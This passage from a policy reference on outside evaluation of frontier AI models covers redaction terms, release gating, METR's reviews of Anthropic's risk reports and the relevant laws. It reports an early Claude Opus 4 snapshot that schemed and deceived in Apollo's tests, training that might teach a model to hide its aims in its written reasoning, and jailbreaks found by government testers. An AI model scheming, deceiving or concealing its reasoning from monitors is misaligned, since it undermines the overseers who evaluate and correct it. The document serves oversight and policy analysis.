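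Developers would soon stop giving access to an evaluator that leaked, so strict confidentiality rules are understandable. But these rules make the best-informed outsiders less free than others to correct a false impression of a company. If a developer exaggerates its safety record in an interview, METR's silence is not evidence either way.

Delay can have much the same effect as suppression when a decision is near. If a finding appears two months after a model's release, customers have already adopted the model. The terms of Transluce's pilot at OpenAI could delay some findings indefinitely, because Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally and can't publish results about such models. If it finds a serious fault in one and OpenAI never releases that model, the fault may never become public. Some of the worst dangers could arise during internal use, so this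 restriction may matter more than any redaction. Transluce can reveal whether OpenAI's redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions, but a favourable public report will cover only released models.

An evaluator that fears losing access might soften its wording or leave out a suspicion it could have defended. This is harder to detect than a redaction because there is no blacked-out passage to disclose. METR has acknowledged that its reliance on good relations with companies influenced some of its judgements. Fixed multi-year agreements would help, since a developer could not respond to one harsh report by cancelling the next project.

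| Arrangement | What the developer can do | What the evaluator may disclose | What a reader can infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR on GPT-5, 2025 | Withhold approval of the whole report | That OpenAI had to approve it, and roughly what is missing | METR stands by its conclusions, but OpenAI accepted every word |
| METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic | Veto publication | That Anthropic removed nothing | The published text is complete, though METR wrote it under a veto |
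| METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic | Redact any non-public information | Whether redactions occurred and mattered | The conclusions are METR's own, but much of the argument is missing |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Request redactions; results on internal-only models stay unpublished | Whether the redactions affected its conclusions, and what access OpenAI refused | Nothing about internal-only models |
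| Apollo at OpenAI | Request redactions; decline to attest to staff statements | How redactions and refusals limit its conclusions | A refusal is a warning if refusals are rare |

### AEF-1 and the wording of redaction clauses

Readers can make such comparisons only if evaluators publish their terms. AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for access, independence and transparency in third-party evaluations. Evaluators can use it to document the conditions they worked under, as Transluce plans to do in its final report on OpenAI. The Forum counts METR's Frontier Risk Report, a Transluce evaluation on mental health and SecureBio's published principles among the early examples of adoption.

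The standard gives readers the same information about different evaluators, which is much better than making them search the footnotes for details about independence. However, the standard is voluntary, and an evaluator can document a bad contract without improving its terms.

The Forum's September letter asks for stricter limits on redaction than current contracts provide. Its signatories would allow redactions only for a limited time, and only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security and public safety. OpenAI can ask Transluce to redact "intellectual property and other non-public information", and Anthropic's right in November covered any non-public information. Almost everything an embedded evaluator sees is non-public, so these clauses cover almost all of it. Evaluators who want better contracts should probably start with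 the phrase "non-public information".

The narrower clause might not have made the details of the November assessment public straight away, since Anthropic could have argued that those useful to competitors were critical intellectual property. The time limit could have made more difference, because training metrics from August 2026 would be worth far less to a rival a year or two later, while researchers could still use them to test whether METR's judgement had been sound.

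### What happened when journals opened up peer review

Medical journals have tested whether telling authors who reviewed their papers improves the reviews. In a trial at the *BMJ*, Susan van Rooyen and colleagues (1999) sent each of 125 papers to two reviewers, one chosen at random to be named to the authors and the other kept anonymous. The two groups hardly differed in the ratings editors gave their reviews, in their recommendations or in the time they took. But 35% of the people asked to be named declined to review, compared with 23% of those who would stay anonymous. At those rates, an editor who wants two reviews has to invite about 3.1 people on average instead of 2.6.

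Elizabeth Walsh and colleagues (2000) got a somewhat more favourable result at the *British Journal of Psychiatry*. Signed reviews were higher in quality, more courteous and took longer to write. Reviewers who signed were also more likely to recommend publication, which could mean they were more constructive or that they were reluctant to offend the authors. About a quarter of the reviewers had refused to sign, so the trial covered only those willing to.

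*BMJ* reviewers were already signing their reports when, in 2010, van Rooyen and colleagues told half of those in a trial that their reports might also appear on the journal's website. The quality of the reports did not change measurably, but these reviewers spent about 25 minutes longer on them. Of the people approached for the trial, 55% declined to take part.

These trials give little reason to hope that evaluators will find more flaws because the public is watching. In Godlee's experiment with planted errors, too, reviewers who signed their reviews found no more of the errors. But AI evaluators already sign their reports, so the open question is how much evidence they publish. The main reasons to publish it are that outsiders could use it to catch mistakes or press for a fix. The trials didn't test whether reviews could be used in these ways, only how good the reviews were.

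The refusals may be the more useful result for AI evaluations. Reviewers who hesitate to sign a harsh report on a powerful colleague are in much the same position as employees who hesitate to criticise their own company to an evaluator. It would be reasonable to publish as much evidence as possible but withhold the names of the employees who supplied it.

### When secrecy is justified

Some findings should stay secret. A full account of how an evaluator got past a model's safeguards would help anyone trying to do the same. The Canadian AI safety institute, whose argument AISI summarises, favours as much transparency as possible but would withhold insights into jailbreaks and sensitive data on chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber dangers. Publishing test questions can also ruin the test, because the questions may end up in the training data of later models.

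Redactions made for competitive reasons are harder to judge. Anthropic removed confidential information from the November assessment. McCandlish conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. Anyone who thinks AI development is already too fast has a reason to accept this argument. But the secrecy also protects Anthropic's lead, so outsiders can't tell how much of it serves safety.

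*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues for publishing as much of the underlying evidence as possible. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity. Rival companies face legal and social obstacles to sharing details privately, so they learn about each other's safety work mainly from public information. Scientists outside the industry could contribute to safety standards if they had the evidence, and they gain less from speed than the companies' employees do. They could also tell which evaluators are competent, which would make it harder for a developer to get away with hiring a friendly one.

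Cotra accepts that some redaction is unavoidable. METR's report on the Hugging Face incident, for instance, included an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code. The aim is that readers need only trust that the evaluators aren't lying, and can assess the difficult judgements themselves. The November assessment fell well short of this.

Cotra and McCandlish are partly talking about different information. Details of how a company monitors its models, or why an attempt to train out deception failed, would mostly help competitors become safer, while details of how it speeds up research would mostly help them move faster. The case for publishing the safety details is therefore much stronger, and a developer that redacts both under the same clause should have to explain why.

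### Confidential readers

A middle option between publishing everything and telling only the developer is to give the full report to someone with authority over the company. For example, the OpenAI board committee that gets Transluce's full report will see what OpenAI removes from the public version, including anything about internal-only models. The committee can also question executives in a way that no outsider can.

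But whoever receives a report in confidence must be able to understand it and willing to act on it. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that scrutinises OpenAI's restructuring, sees early signs that the nonprofit isn't overseeing the company as closely as its agreements with state attorneys general were meant to ensure, and that it may lack the necessary staff and access. The group acknowledges that much of the relevant information is not public. If the group is right, an unredacted report could go to people who cannot check the company's reply.

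Regulators have fewer ties to the company and can compare several developers. According to PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*, a machine-written summary, METR suggested in a 2025 note that sensitive information be shared in tiers, with government bodies, external researchers or trusted intermediaries. METR also warned that disclosure rules could encourage developers to avoid discovering risks. For the November assessment, Mowshowitz endorses the more forceful step of having Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena would get the evidence to people with real power, but some of it might leak, and other developers might then show their evaluators less.

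A second evaluator could read the unredacted evidence at much lower risk. It would sign the same confidentiality agreement as the first and publish a page or two saying whether it reached the same conclusion and how confident it was. For the November assessment, this would show whether other competent people would interpret the same ambiguous evidence as METR did, which the redactions left open. Anthropic would have to trust a few more people with its secrets, but competitors would learn almost nothing from the result.

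## Tying findings to the release decision

Under most current arrangements, a developer is free to do nothing about a fault that an evaluator reports. A stricter agreement can require the developer to respond publicly to each finding, to act when a result crosses a threshold set in advance, or to delay the release until the evaluator agrees to it. The strictest option is a law that lets a regulator block the release.

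### From advice to a veto

Advice works well when the developer did not know about a fault and can fix it easily. It is much less effective when the fix would take months. Because evaluators often give advice in private, outsiders may never learn that a developer ignored it.

Requiring developers to publish a response to each finding would at least make inaction visible. It would also show how many findings companies had quietly fixed, which the Belfer Center's researchers could not determine for the 154 significant findings without a public response. A developer can defeat the purpose with a sentence that fits any finding, such as "we take this seriously and continue to improve our safeguards". In a useful response, the company names the change and its date, or admits that it will release the model anyway and explains why.

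A threshold fixed in advance is stronger, because the developer commits to it well before launch. The developer promises to take certain steps before launch if a model can do a certain dangerous thing. It can still weaken that promise by rewording the threshold, by using tests too easy to reveal whether a model has crossed it, or by promising very little. According to METR, Anthropic wrote in its February 2026 risk report that its risk reports would need to be more comprehensive if it became less confident that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research. That is sensible, but it requires more reporting and does not delay a release.

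The wording of a threshold also determines what happens when the evidence is unclear. In June 2026, METR could not put an upper limit on Claude Mythos 5's abilities because it had too few hard tasks. That result would be a pass under a rule that blocks a release only when an evaluator demonstrates danger, but a fail under a rule that requires an evaluator to show that the model is below the threshold, at least until someone builds harder tests. METR thought Mythos 5 was probably below the level that worried it, so the second rule might have delayed the release unnecessarily.

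Under a hold, the developer agrees by contract not to release until the evaluator is satisfied. The developer can get around this by hiring a lenient evaluator, agreeing on a narrow scope, or calling the launch a "preview" that the contract does not cover. If the contract treats ten days' silence as consent, the developer could also release simply because the evaluator was too busy to reply.

A regulator's great advantage over a contractor is that a developer cannot dismiss it. But legislators can leave the regulator without enough technical staff, or exempt models that a company uses only internally. A government that wants its own companies to beat foreign competitors may also grant waivers.

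### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it gave Apollo Research an early snapshot to test. The snapshot schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised against deploying it internally or publicly. Anthropic disclosed this advice in the system card it published with the model.

Anthropic explained there that the snapshot followed harmful instructions in its system prompt, the text that sets up a model for a task, far too readily. Many of Apollo's tests used the system prompt to tell the model to pursue a goal at any cost, so this defect would have made the results much worse. Anthropic had largely fixed the defect before the release. It had not repeated Apollo's exact tests on later snapshots, but its own tests made it confident that such behaviour had become rarer and less severe.

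Anthropic did not release the snapshot that Apollo objected to, so in one sense it followed the advice. But Anthropic had seen similar problems in its own testing and would probably have fixed them anyway. Nothing public indicates that Apollo's advice delayed or stopped the release of the final model, and it is unclear whether the warning made the fix more thorough. Apollo had also advised against using the snapshot internally, but it is unclear whether Anthropic's staff continued to use it.

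Apollo could have repeated its tests on the release version. Good results would have removed its objection, and bad results would have made its advice much harder for Anthropic to set aside.

For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR asked Anthropic about a "deceptive AI" persona in early snapshots of Opus 4 and what the company had done about it. Anthropic supplied evidence and allowed METR to talk to Apollo. METR mostly agreed that Opus 4 was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. This is reassuring about the model, but Opus 4 had been public for five months by then.

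### Flaws that government testers found

The clearest cases of outsiders changing a product come from the British and American government institutes. In September 2025, OpenAI described one involving ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a computer for its user. American testers had found two security flaws that an attacker could combine to take control of the computer the agent was using, with a success rate of about 50%. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. The product had already been released when the testers found the flaws, so their work did not affect the decision to launch it.

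British testers attacked OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, and OpenAI strengthened them in response. Anthropic wrote in the same month that a universal jailbreak found by government testers had led it to restructure its safeguards instead of fixing a single vulnerability. OpenAI also said it had fixed the GPT-5.5 jailbreak described earlier, though AISI could not verify this.

By the counterfactual test, the findings that came before a launch changed the release, because users got a model with different safeguards. A developer's own staff might have found some of the same flaws a few weeks later, but outsiders can't check whether they would have.

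These faults were also easy to demonstrate and fairly simple to fix. An engineer who watches a jailbreak work does not need persuading, and building a better filter rarely delays a launch. The cases are good evidence that developers act on findings of this kind, but much weaker evidence of what a developer would do if the only remedy were to hold a model back for six months.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

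Anthropic's risk reports make broader claims about danger, which no patch can settle. METR has published reviews of them on five occasions.

| Review | Subject | Verdict | What changed | Effect on release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Agreed that risk was very low | Anthropic revised the report, including its account of training | None; both models were already public |
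| March 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Agreed that risk was very low but not negligible | Anthropic revised the report | None; the model had been public for weeks |
| May 2026 | Automated research by Opus 4.6 | Agreed that risk was very low, but found the argument inadequate | METR expected a correction to the account of a staff survey | None; the model had been public for months |
| October 2026 | Misalignment in models of mid-July 2026 | Agreed that risk was low, mainly because capabilities were limited | Not known | None for models already released |
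| November 2026 | Automated research by models of mid-July 2026 | Agreed that risk was low, but an early warning threshold had plausibly been crossed | Not known | None for models already released |

The first review had the most visible effect on Anthropic's own beliefs. METR asked whether training had put pressure on the model's written reasoning, since a model that learns to write acceptable reasoning may stop revealing its real aims in it. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

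An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and six significant objections. The published version listed nine minor and three significant ones, some of them new. However, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) described the exercise as practice for possible future obligations and covered models that Anthropic had already deployed. The review could improve the report's argument, and perhaps the training of later models, but it came too late to affect the release of the models it covered.

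In March 2026, METR wrote that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if Opus 4.6 had not already been public for weeks without a major incident. This is a reasonable use of evidence, but it means METR could not have given the same review before release.

The May review shows the problem more clearly. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees about whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, because most of its autonomy tests had become too easy. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. The published result would have been the same whether all 16 privately put the chance at 40% or at 1%.

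Five of the 16 survey participants did not choose the lowest answer at first. Anthropic asked those five to clarify what they meant, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never answered the question directly. METR expected Anthropic to correct this, so it dropped one significant and one minor objection in an updated version of its review. METR kept its criticism of the survey's answer options and its main conclusion that the evidence was inadequate.

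METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests supported that conclusion and nobody had credibly reported the model automating a key field of research. Based only on the evidence in Anthropic's original report, METR would probably have disagreed. If a hold had been in force before the release, Anthropic might therefore have had to produce better evidence first. But METR's own tests might have been enough to lift the hold, so it is unclear from the record whether a hold would have changed the release date.

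Anthropic has since raised its rating of the risk its models posed in February from very low to low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic's February report had not considered the platforms on which contractors chat with models to provide feedback. METR did not review the biological sections of that report, so it could not have caught the omission.

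In October, Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low, but mainly because the models could not yet do enough damage. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". A verdict based on limited capabilities gets weaker as models become more capable, and Anthropic had already released two newer models, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, by the time the review appeared. It would make sense for such a verdict to lapse automatically when the next model is released, so that nobody cites it for a system it did not cover.

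The November review is the only one of the five in which METR thought Anthropic might have missed that a model had crossed one of its own thresholds. Mowshowitz reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, writing that models appeared to have already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. METR published the review only on 5 November, so any response may still be under way.

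In all five reviews, METR agreed with Anthropic about the overall level of risk. That may well be because Anthropic was right. But because they agreed, the reviews never tested whether Anthropic would hold back a model that METR considered too dangerous to release.

### When a threshold moves

Anthropic's thresholds are part of its responsible scaling policy, a voluntary safety policy that the company can revise. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February, and by 8 July the company had moved to *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

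The largest change came with version 3.0, in which Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. Anthropic also turned some safeguards, including a demanding security standard, into recommendations for the whole industry. The company argued that some promises made sense only if competitors matched them, because otherwise it could fall behind and safety would suffer. It did not lower any safeguard already in place. Although version 3.0 removed the commitment to pause, it also introduced the regular risk reports that METR now reviews, which gave outsiders a much better view of Anthropic's reasoning.

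Anthropic changed the definitions of two thresholds between the February and August risk reports, one for automating AI research and one for developing novel biological and chemical weapons. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz found the first new definition harder to parse but acceptable. The second worried Mowshowitz more because it now covers only whether a model could substitute for scarce human experts, and leaves out other ways a model might help.

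A new definition can also be stricter. In May, METR had objected that ruling out full automation was not enough. Research could still speed up enormously if AI did all the engineering and ran every experiment while people only chose the direction. A threshold for dramatic acceleration covers that case, and a model would cross it earlier than a threshold for full automation.

Mowshowitz expects developers to take thresholds seriously but not literally. He predicts that a company would find a reason to change the rule if a model crossed a threshold in a way that seemed harmless, and would treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed it even if it technically hadn't. This is a fairly generous prediction, and the second response would be welcome. But if he is right, the threshold adds little to the company's own judgement at the time, and the purpose of setting it in advance was to avoid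 relying on that judgement with a launch approaching.

Mowshowitz accepts that companies must sometimes be able to relax their rules, since a rule that nobody can relax will be weak from the start. The bar for relaxing a rule should be much higher when a decision is pending. A developer could address this by applying the old wording to any model whose testing has begun, and by publishing the next model's results under both the old and new wording. Readers could then see whether the change had turned a fail into a pass.

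### Looking for a blocked release

No outside evaluator's finding demonstrably blocked a release in any of the cases above. This is weak evidence about how often findings block releases, because a blocked release can be hard to recognise from outside. A developer that shelves a model has little reason to announce it, and one that postpones a launch by two weeks may never have published the original date.

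Outsiders who know only that a model is unreleased cannot tell whether an evaluator influenced that decision. For example, Anthropic's August risk report describes "Model 2", which is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and which the company intends to use only internally. Mowshowitz suggests several plausible reasons, including that the model may be specialised for internal work, that it may be too dangerous to release, or that a release might speed up competitors.

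Developers sometimes hold models back. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Dario Amodei counts delaying Mythos among the decisions that cost Anthropic money and benefited safety. This is good evidence that a developer can delay a launch, but Amodei presents the delay as Anthropic's own choice, so it doesn't show that an outsider can force one.

Developers could make such cases visible by recording the planned release date before an evaluation begins and publishing it afterwards, along with any change and the reason for it. Disclosing the date would be harmless once the model was out.

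### What a strict gate would cost

A rule that stopped every release an evaluator objected to would also stop some sound ones. Suppose evaluators examine 1,000 releases, of which 5% have a serious flaw. They detect 60% of the flawed releases and wrongly object to 10% of the sound ones. The rule would then stop 30 flawed releases and 95 sound ones, so only 24% of the stops would be justified. These rates are all assumptions, and the table shows the results for other values.

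| Releases with a serious flaw | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Justified stops | Unjustified stops | Share of stops justified | Flaws missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60% | 10% | 6 | 99 | 6% | 4 |
| 5% | 60% | 10% | 30 | 95 | 24% | 20 |
| 5% | 90% | 10% | 45 | 95 | 32% | 5 |
| 5% | 60% | 2% | 30 | 19 | 61% | 20 |
| 20% | 60% | 10% | 120 | 80 | 60% | 80 |

Raising detection from 60% to 90% catches 15 more flawed releases but raises the share of stops that are justified only from 24% to 32%. Cutting false alarms from 10% to 2% instead raises that share to 61%. Evaluators who want the power to stop releases therefore need to know their false alarm rate as well as their detection rate. The auditing games described earlier included too few clean models to estimate a false alarm rate.

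A gate can be worth having even if most of its stops are mistakes. In the 24% case, the gate makes 125 stops to catch 30 flaws, or about 4.2 stops per flaw. If each stop postpones $140 million in sales, as in the earlier example of a two-week delay, catching one flaw postpones about $580 million in sales. Much of that money would arrive later, so the true cost is lower. This is cheap for a flaw that could contribute to a catastrophe, but expensive for one that the developer could patch a week after release without much harm in between.

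If only 1% of releases are seriously flawed, the figure rises to 17.5 stops per flaw, or about $2.5 billion. Developers would soon lobby against such a gate, arguing that 99 of every 100 models are sound.

A second check can prevent many false stops. Suppose each objection triggers a five-day hold while another team examines the finding, and only a confirmed objection extends the stop to 30 days in total. If the second team confirms 90% of real flaws and 10% of false alarms, 27 flawed releases and about ten sound ones are stopped for the full 30 days, so about 74% of the long stops are justified. The 95 sound releases that drew objections would lose about 710 days in total (85.5 × 5 + 9.5 × 30), a quarter of the 2,850 they would lose if every objection led straight to a 30-day stop. But the second check would let through three more flawed releases, and it would save less time if both teams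 made the same mistakes.

### Who should have the last word

Developers generally want outside checks to complement their own decisions, not replace them. In all three roles that the Frontier Model Forum gives third parties, they supply evidence for the developer's decision. Developers have good reason to prefer this arrangement, since they know their models best and are legally responsible for them. An evaluator with a veto would also be blamed for missing a danger but seldom for causing a delay, so it would have a reason to object too often.

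Amodei has defended the changes to Anthropic's policy on similar grounds. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, had criticised the company for abandoning its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei said the changes were necessary for flexibility. Amodei also argued that Anthropic can raise standards across the industry far more effectively if its own models are at the frontier.

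That argument may be right, but it counts against almost any long delay. A company that believes safety depends on its staying at the frontier will tend to see a six-month delay as dangerous, whatever the evaluator has found. This is a reason to involve someone outside the company in the decision.

Critics also reply that a check is weak if the developer can cancel it. Gyges argues that Anthropic could have signed a legal agreement giving a real auditor enforceable powers beyond the right to publish, and chose not to. Existing powers can also go unused. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors, can request an outside review of a risk report, but Mowshowitz noted that it had not done so for the August report. Still, he thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have so far made what seem like good release decisions, given what they knew.

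A developer could keep the final decision on a release and still make an evaluator's objection hard to ignore. An objection would block the release unless the company's board voted to overrule it and, on the same day, published both the objection and the board's reasons. The board could dismiss an obvious false alarm within hours. If it overruled a serious warning, customers and regulators would know before they relied on the model, and later evaluators could check who was right.

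## What laws and agreements require

Outside evaluators usually get access to an AI company, and the right to publish what they find, through a contract that the company was free to refuse. Legislators have started to write parts of such contracts into law. So far, most of the rules they have enacted require developers to describe how they manage risk, and few require them to let anyone check.

### State laws in California, New York and Illinois

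California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. All three laws put their heaviest duties on large frontier developers, which are companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

The three laws are very similar, as DLA Piper (2026) explains. Developers must publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report on each new model, and send state officials their assessments of catastrophic risk and reports of critical safety incidents. They have 15 days to report an incident in California and 72 hours in New York. In Illinois, the report on a new model must also summarise any role outside evaluators played, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying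 so.

A published framework still gives outsiders written criteria and gives the state grounds to act if a developer ignores its own rules. But the developer writes those rules and can change them. Illinois requires only that the developer publish a material change, with a justification, within 30 days. A rule like that would not have stopped Anthropic from redefining two of its thresholds between its February and August risk reports.

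Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that none of the laws counts lawful federal government activity as a catastrophic risk, so a lawful military use of a model would fall outside the assessments.

### The Illinois audit

Illinois is the only one of the three states to require an audit. Each large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as one, whichever is later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would also have required yearly independent audits.

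The developer chooses the auditor. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lists the main conditions, including demonstrated expertise in the safety of frontier models and freedom from financial conflicts. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. That should stop a developer from hiring an auditor in which it owns shares. It is less clear whether the rule would exclude Accenture, which profits when Anthropic's models sell well, or a nonprofit that uses a developer's models for free. The audit fee presumably doesn't count as a financial interest, because otherwise no auditor could be paid. The auditor therefore still has a reason to please the developer.

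According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the auditor judges whether the developer complied with the law's framework requirements and assesses its internal controls. Unlike many evaluations, such an audit can be failed, but a company could fail because it promised too much. Suppose one developer makes 40 precise commitments and breaks three, while a rival makes ten vague ones and keeps them all. The rival gets the cleaner report even if its models are more dangerous. Both companies have until 2028 to simplify their frameworks.

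The law is stronger on publication. Within 30 days, the developer must post a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and send them to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The developer can remove passages but can't suppress the whole report, which OpenAI could have done with METR's report on GPT-5.

Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and Wilson Sonsini notes that it bars private lawsuits. A bad audit does not block a release. An annual audit would usually come too late to do so, because a model released at a random time of year would wait six months on average for the next audit. The audit could still change how the company handles later models.

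The law's internal reporting rules may also help evaluators more than its drafters expected. Developers must run an anonymous internal reporting process, send monthly updates to employees who use it, and give officers and directors a summary every quarter. An employee who is afraid to talk to an outside evaluator would have another way to raise a problem, and an auditor could check what the company did about it.

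### Europe's code of practice and the Commission's powers

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce systemic risks, but does not require an outside evaluator. Developers can sign the code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories agree to use independent external evaluators unless a model is demonstrably as safe as one they have already assessed, or they have searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

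Signatories choose their own evaluators. They give the evaluators' reports to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, but the public may see only a summary of the developer's own report. Signatories also promise not to go ahead with a model whose systemic risks are unacceptable, but they judge this themselves. Companies can refuse to sign, as Meta did in 2025, but must then demonstrate compliance another way.

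The Commission has had stronger powers of its own since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access, including to source code. If it finds a serious systemic risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. None of the American laws gives a public body the power to pick the evaluator, order access and take a model off the market.

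The EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The European Commission's own evaluation will therefore usually come after release, and it is uncertain how far the Commission could examine a model that a company uses only internally.

The AI Office also needs enough people. A commentary on artificialintelligenceact.eu praises the technical staff it has hired but supports expanding its safety unit to 100 people. The unit has to deal with every major developer that sells in Europe, and working with a few of them already stretches METR's 25 technical staff.

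### Thirty days for the federal government

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that the order encourages developers to give the federal government and certain operators of critical infrastructure access to advanced models 30 days before release. An earlier draft proposed 90 days. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports that Trump was due to sign that draft in late May but delayed after objections from industry, including from David Sacks, an investor and former White House adviser on AI.

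The shorter window of 30 days could still support serious work. It contains about 21 working days, slightly more than the European benchmark and about twice what METR had with each of two Anthropic models in September. Ninety days would have left much more time to build new tests and check fixes. The greater weakness is that the review is voluntary, so a developer can offer less time, or none, and can release the model whatever the government finds.

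Some developers had already agreed to similar reviews, as EY notes. In May, the federal testing centre, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, developers may supply versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, which lets testers measure what a model could do if someone bypassed those safeguards.

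The order also called for a framework for these reviews by 1 August. Officials finished it on time, but the White House would not tell Semafor whether it would publish the framework. In a letter of 9 September, advocates asked Trump to release it and objected to a confidential process (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Some details of the tests should stay secret, but the rules of the process should be public, because without them outsiders can't tell what would count as a bad result or who would hear about it.

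PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) described the centre's informal reporting line to the White House, which the secrecy makes more worrying. An administration that wants American companies to move fast could use that line to play down an inconvenient finding, and nobody outside would know. There is no public evidence that it has done so.

### The White House accord

In September 2026, Trump asked the companies for more, though again without legal force. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord with Trump on 29 September. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. The companies agreed to four layers of control:

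1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the others and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

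The fourth layer would make a named group of directors responsible for acting on the findings, a step that the state laws mostly neglect. But the accord creates no regulatory duty. Trump called it "morally binding", and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as formalising self-regulation. Anthropic's Dario Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start".

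The wording also defines the auditor's job loosely. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported that auditors would assess whether AI systems are working as their designers intended. A model can do what its designers intended and still be dangerous, for example if they wanted it to be very good at finding security holes. Desai adds that two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. One of them could hire the firm that helped design its controls.

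*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies each agreed to form their internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to convene the board committee.

Under the timetable, companies can hire an auditor a month before they need any standards for the auditor to check. An auditor hired that early could point out that the draft standards are weak, but if it helps to write them, it will later be reviewing its own advice. The timetable sets no deadline for auditors to finish.

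### The Great American AI Act draft

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) proposes much stricter audits than any American law now in force. The bill is a discussion draft, dated the same day as Trump's executive order, and is not legally binding.

Each large frontier developer would have to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO) within a year of enactment and every six months after that. The director of the federal testing centre would license the IVOs. The developer would have to give its IVO timely access to the unredacted records, staff and systems the IVO reasonably needs. The developer could impose narrow security and confidentiality rules, but the IVO would have to describe in its report any material limit on its work.

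The IVO would judge whether the developer's framework is adequate as well as whether the developer followed it, so developers could no longer pass easily by making vague promises. The standard for adequacy is less satisfactory because IVOs must decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which the draft defines as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, in certain ways. Two honest IVOs could agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about whether faster medical research is worth a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster.

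Other provisions address problems described earlier in this reference:

- The director could order an extra audit to reproduce an earlier one's findings, much as engineers back-checked the auditors in Gujarat.
- An IVO would lose its licence if the models it had verified turned out not to have acceptable protection against catastrophic risk, or if its methods had become obsolete.
- If new information overturned a favourable verdict, the IVO would have seven days to report it and the developer another seven to respond.
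- After each audit, the developer would have 30 days to file its response, with the IVO's signed opinion on whether that response was adequate.

But the developer would still choose its IVO, and Gujarat's auditors were dishonest under that arrangement even though they were licensed. The draft would also protect IVOs from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had audited. Small nonprofits might not risk doing the work without this protection, but it would remove one of the penalties for a careless audit, so preventing careless audits would depend more on the director.

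The public would learn less than under the Illinois law. Audit reports would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and the director would publish only periodic summaries of the combined findings. Those summaries would not show customers how a particular developer had done.

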